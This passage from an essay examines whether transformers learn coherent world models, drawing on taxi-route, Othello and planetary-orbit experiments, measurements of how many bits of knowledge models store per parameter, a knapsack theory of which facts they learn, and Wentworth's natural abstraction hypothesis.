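Vafa and colleagues turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into sequences of directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The transformers did very well by the usual measures: nearly 100% of their turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other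 streets. Forced detours also made the transformers' route planning break down.

A lack of storage is unlikely to have caused the incoherent map. Language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, according to measurements described below, and at that rate the map would fit into fewer than 150,000 parameters, a tiny network by current standards. Computing time may have played a part, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers to work out each turn. The training data offer a simpler explanation. A false street doesn't raise the training error if no ordinary route makes the network use it, and a route to a destination contains few mistakes that a driver would have to recover from. The constrained optimum for such data can therefore include an incoherent map.

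Results from the board game Othello also point to the training data. In the tests of compression and distinction, a network trained on synthetic games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. The rules are the same in both cases, and synthetic games should, if anything, require more capacity, since they include positions that good players would avoid. But training on those positions also pushes the network to get them right.

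Kumar and colleagues recount that a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves encoded the state of the board. A later analysis found that it tracked the board with many narrow rules. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule assigns B4, C4 and D4 to that player. The rule ignores the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong.

Kumar and colleagues treat this as an example of fracture, but a limit on computing time could also produce it. The general rule of Othello is to follow each line outwards from the new disc until it reaches another disc of the same colour, and flip everything in between. That takes several steps in sequence, and a network with few layers can perform only a few. The alternative is to check all possible lines at once. There are only about 1,000 combinations of a starting square, a direction and a number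 of discs to flip, so a list of special cases can be complete and exactly right. Similarly, the rule 54 models without enough time for the short rule needed a longer description. The Othello network still has a world model, because its narrow rules all contribute to one representation of the board, which helps predict many different moves.

It is less clear how far the network relies on the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks on arbitrary labels, the networks tended to give the same label to boards with the same legal moves, even when the boards otherwise differed. A capacity limit could explain this merging, but so could the training objective alone, because the final layers only have to output the legal moves. The network must still keep other differences between boards somewhere, since they affect which moves are legal later. Fine-tuning may therefore pick up the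 distinctions that are easiest to reach and miss some that the network uses.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on simulated planets, and the result is harder to reconcile with the argument. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, but the transformer's predictions did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for formulas that fit the predictions, they found a different, nonsensical one for each slice of the data.

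Here the network has split what should be one law into several. A shortage of parameters can't be the reason, because Newton's formula is far shorter than any collection of substitutes. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with a GPT-2-scale transformer and up to 20 billion tokens of data, and says the cause is still unclear.

One possible cause is that the task didn't require the transformer to compute forces. Kepler predicted orbits with ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, whereas the force on the planet is proportional to it. A perfect predictor of orbits could therefore lack information about the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. A planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, so the predicted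 force should still fall with the square of the distance. In a broader test that wasn't specifically about forces, the transformer's predictions on new tasks also bore little relation to those of a learner that was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

The premise that the constrained optimum is a model therefore holds only under certain conditions. Scarce parameters favour a model if the questions are so varied that a table of answers would need too many parameters. If the questions are narrow or there is little time to answer each one, habits can be the better solution. The networks in the street and planet cases also seem to have had more than enough parameters, so we can't infer from them what a network would do if it could barely hold the map or the law. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test were also better at learning new tasks that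 depend on the underlying state, so the difference between a model and a set of habits matters in practice.

### How much fits, and what goes in first

Knowing how much a network can hold helps predict which parts of the world it keeps. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and counted the facts they could reproduce. Gu and colleagues report that these models stored about two bits per parameter under a variety of training conditions. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memorisation. Both figures are well below the 16 or 32 bits that a computer typically uses to store a parameter during training.

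Gu and colleagues ask how a model divides this capacity when its training text comes from two sources. They compare it to packing the most valuable items into a knapsack with limited room. The value of a bit is how much it lowers the average prediction error. For facts that come up equally often, every bit is worth the same until the model has learned them all. For general web text, each additional bit is worth less, because the model learns the most useful patterns first.

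Suppose a collection of facts takes up 1,000 bits, and each bit spent on it is worth 1 unit. The m-th bit spent on web text is worth (10,000/m)^1.283 units, which falls to 1 at the ten-thousandth bit. The exponent comes from the curve that Gu and colleagues fitted, and the other numbers are invented.

| Capacity in bits | Spent on web text | Spent on the facts | Share of the facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
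| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,500 | 10,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The model with 5,000 bits could hold all the facts five times over, but it learns none of them because web text is a better use of every bit it has. Increasing capacity by just 10%, from 10,000 bits to 11,000, takes the model from learning none of the facts to learning all of them. If the facts came up twice as often, each of their bits would be worth 2 units, and the model would start to learn them at about 5,800 bits.

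Gu and colleagues looked for this jump in models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. When they held the mixture fixed and increased the model's size, the share of facts it could reproduce stayed close to zero and then rose quickly to more than 60%. Increasing the share of biographies in the mixture had a similar effect. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text and about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%.

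Too little exposure could also explain these results, so the researchers trained a model with 70 million parameters for 16 times as long, with biographies making up 20% of the text. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still reproduced almost none of the facts. It did learn them at somewhat higher shares, but the training time it needed grew at least exponentially as the share fell. The cause therefore remains somewhat uncertain, because a strict capacity limit, which would make the facts impossible to learn below the threshold, would look much the same as extremely slow learning in any experiment of practical length.

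A further experiment is more persuasive because it tests a surprising prediction of the knapsack theory, that a model can learn more biographies when the text contains fewer of them. If the text devotes the same space to fewer biographies, each one appears more often, and its facts become more valuable per bit. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of the 1.28 million biographies, accuracy on the full set rose from almost zero to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, it stayed almost zero.

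The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency a fact needs for a model of size M to learn it is proportional to 1/M^1.283, so doubling the model's size should let it learn facts that are about 2.4 times rarer. In experiments with biographies of varying frequency, the exponent was 1.152, which means about 2.2 times rarer for each doubling. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of relation in three families of published models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact comes up. The exponent differed between families.

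These experiments mostly concern isolated facts, while a world model consists largely of rules. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump for one rule, calculating the slope of a line through two points. The knapsack theory explains this result less well. Although there were almost 100 million possible pairs of points, the rule is short and should take few bits to store. If a model with 70 million parameters fails to learn it, the difficulty may be finding the rule rather than storing it.

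### Knowledge that is useful in many places

The theory also assumes that the two sources of text share no information. If knowledge is useful in several places, its value is the sum of its values in each. Suppose a model has room only for knowledge that is used at least once in a million tokens, and ten subjects each require the same calculation once in five million. One shared procedure would be used twice in a million tokens, so it is worth storing. Separate versions for each subject would all fall below the threshold.

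A tight limit therefore favours general knowledge over special cases, provided that training can discover the shared procedure. The skull networks suggest that it often doesn't. When training fails to find the procedure, the small network learns nothing about the rarer subjects, whereas a network with room to spare learns a fractured version of the knowledge. Testing the model only on common subjects would not reveal this gap. Gu and colleagues draw a related lesson for developers who use small models to choose training data for large ones, which is that a source from which a small model learns nothing may be very useful to a larger one.

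Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more ambitious proposal about what learners keep. Most details of a physical system affect only their immediate surroundings. The exact position of an air molecule affects the molecules next to it, but a thermometer across the room responds only to the temperature. Wentworth suggests that the information relevant at a distance usually fits into a small summary, and that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

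In his mathematical argument, he compares the world to a game of telephone. Suppose a message has two bits, and each player passes on the first bit with a 10% chance of error and the second without error. The next player has 0.53 bits of information about the original first bit. After ten players only 0.008 bits remain, while the second bit is intact. Wentworth's theorem is that in a sufficiently long chain, only information that the players pass on perfectly survives. A learner that has room for one bit and must answer questions about distant players should therefore store the second bit.

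But a learner might do better to store the first bit if questions about the next player come up more often or matter more. The theorem describes how information spreads through the world, so concluding anything about a learner's memory requires a further assumption about its tasks. In a detailed 2023 review, Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan similarly argued that Wentworth's theorems didn't yet support his claim that different learners converge on the same abstractions, and that there was little experimental evidence for it.

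Gu and colleagues' results suggest that when a network's parameters are limited, how often information appears in the training data is a better guide to what the network keeps than how far that information's influence reaches. Reach matters indirectly, since information that affects many parts of the world will tend to be useful in many parts of the text. But a network may fail to learn even useful information. Gravity shaped every orbit in the transformer's training data, so by either standard Newton's law should have been among the first things it kept, yet the transformer did not learn it.
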